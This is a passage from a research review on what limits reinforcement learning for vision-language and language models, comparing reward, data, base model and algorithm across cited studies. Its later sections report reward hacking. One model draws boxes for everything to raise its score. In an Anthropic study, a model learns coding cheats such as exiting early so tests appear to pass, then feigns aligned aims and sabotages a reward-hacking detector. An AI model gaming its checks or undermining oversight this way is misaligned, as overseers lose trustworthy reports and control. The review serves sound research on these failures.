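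Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, changed the data more systematically. Half of their reward was for correctness and half was for format. They generated pictures of labelled points on a grid, with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The policy has to find the right point before it can read the answer.

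They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 30 steps on mixtures of these pictures and ordinary image questions, then tested it on more crowded pictures. Accuracy fell 1.0 point after training on ordinary questions alone, but rose 27.5 points when a third of the questions used the new pictures and 33.0 points when all of them did. Training only on the new pictures reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%, but with the one-third mixture it was 51.9%. They ran each mixture only once.

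In another comparison, the researchers added a caption from which the policy could work out the answer. The images, reward and number of steps stayed the same, but the gain on images without captions fell from 32.3 to 12.0 points. Even with a correct reward, a policy can therefore learn little about images if it can get the answer from the text in the prompt.

### The starting model and earlier training

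Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, held the reward fixed and varied the model, the algorithm and the training stages. These are average accuracies on four benchmarks of illustrated mathematics, with SFT standing for supervised fine-tuning:

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
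| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

The starting model made the largest difference. Fine-tuning before DAPO added 7.0 points for the weakest model and nothing for the strongest. According to the researchers, this is because weak models produce too many groups in which every answer is wrong, and fine-tuning reduces the number of such groups.

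They also found that fine-tuning on 2,000 examples could match GRPO on 20,000. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its experiment, reinforcement learning on 3,000 examples scored 60.4, while supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 scored 59.5. With equal amounts of data, reinforcement learning's advantage was 4.2 points on reading text and charts but only 0.3 on questions that rely mainly on knowledge.

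The second study used "reinforcement learning" to mean direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, unlike GRPO, trains on stored pairs of better and worse responses and does not sample or score new ones. In each study, the method that learned from fewer examples also got more information from each one. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning examples contained reasoning written by Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, while GRPO had only the final answers. Song and colleagues' DPO used both responses in each pair, while fine-tuning used only the better one. This difference, again in the data, may explain much of the disagreement.

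Experience from large training runs is also evidence against singling out the reward as the hardest part. The GLM developers, whose run was hampered by weak verifiers, report failures at every layer, from data to infrastructure.

### Faults that a rising reward hides

The main reason to think reward is the hardest part is that its faults are hard to notice. A flawed reward can make the score rise, as when VLM-R1's policy drew boxes for everything named in the prompt, while poor data often lead to a low score that prompts someone to investigate.

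But data faults can go unnoticed in the same way. In Ye and colleagues' run with captions, the accuracy part of the reward reached at least 0.97, although the model had learned much less about finding points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with varying shares of wrong labels. One Llama model's training reward rose almost identically whatever the share, because the model learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

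Overfitting can also make the reward rise while accuracy falls. Yu and colleagues saw this pattern in their GRPO runs and called it reward hacking. But their reward mostly checked answers against references, so the policy may have overfitted its training questions instead. Scoring answers to unseen questions from the same source with the same rule would help distinguish the two. Overfitting would lower the reward on those questions, while a loophole in the rule would keep it high.

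The better argument for the claim is that developers can inspect a dataset before training, but a reward has to work on responses that do not exist yet. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If it also wrongly rejected 10% of right answers from each model, the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers would be 0.58 for the weak model and 0.07 for the strong one. The experiment was run outside reinforcement learning, so it does not show how fast a verifier deteriorates during training.

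Data also become outdated, but this is easier to detect. When questions become too easy, there are more groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and a developer can count them. But answers that fool the verifier are recorded as successes. The reward may therefore well be the hardest component to get right in long runs and on open-ended tasks. The argument is much weaker for counting or multiple-choice questions with reliable answers.

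### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A faulty reward may also affect behaviour outside the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where these cheats could work.

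As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious requests, pretend to share its developers' aims and sabotage safety work. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversations but not in many agentic tasks.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, even though the model still cheated. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on what the model learns about what its behaviour means, not only on the faulty reward. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the cheats, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

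This experiment and *Countdown-Code*, in which cheating spread from fine-tuning examples, used only text and code. It is unclear whether a VLM that learns to draw extra boxes would become less trustworthy elsewhere, since it could learn to do this without representing it as cheating.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. The experiments on VLMs neither confirm nor refute his forecast.

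### A fair test

To compare the causes fairly, researchers would have to vary the reward, data, starting model and algorithm in one experiment. Two options for each give 16 combinations, or 48 runs with three random seeds. This design would also show whether the factors interact, for example whether an algorithm helps one model and harms another. Yu and colleagues varied most of these factors but used only one reward. Xu and colleagues varied the labels and kept the same scoring rule.

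The options would have to be ones that competent developers might choose. Comparing a broken reward with two good datasets would exaggerate the reward's importance. The models should come from several families, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi also recommend random and format rewards as baselines, tests newer than the models, and a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward.

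Even this would mainly measure how much damage faults cause. To measure difficulty, researchers could plant one realistic fault in each component and ask several teams to find and repair it without telling them where it is. If the reward is the hardest part to get right, its faults should take longer to find or come back more often after a repair than faults in other components.
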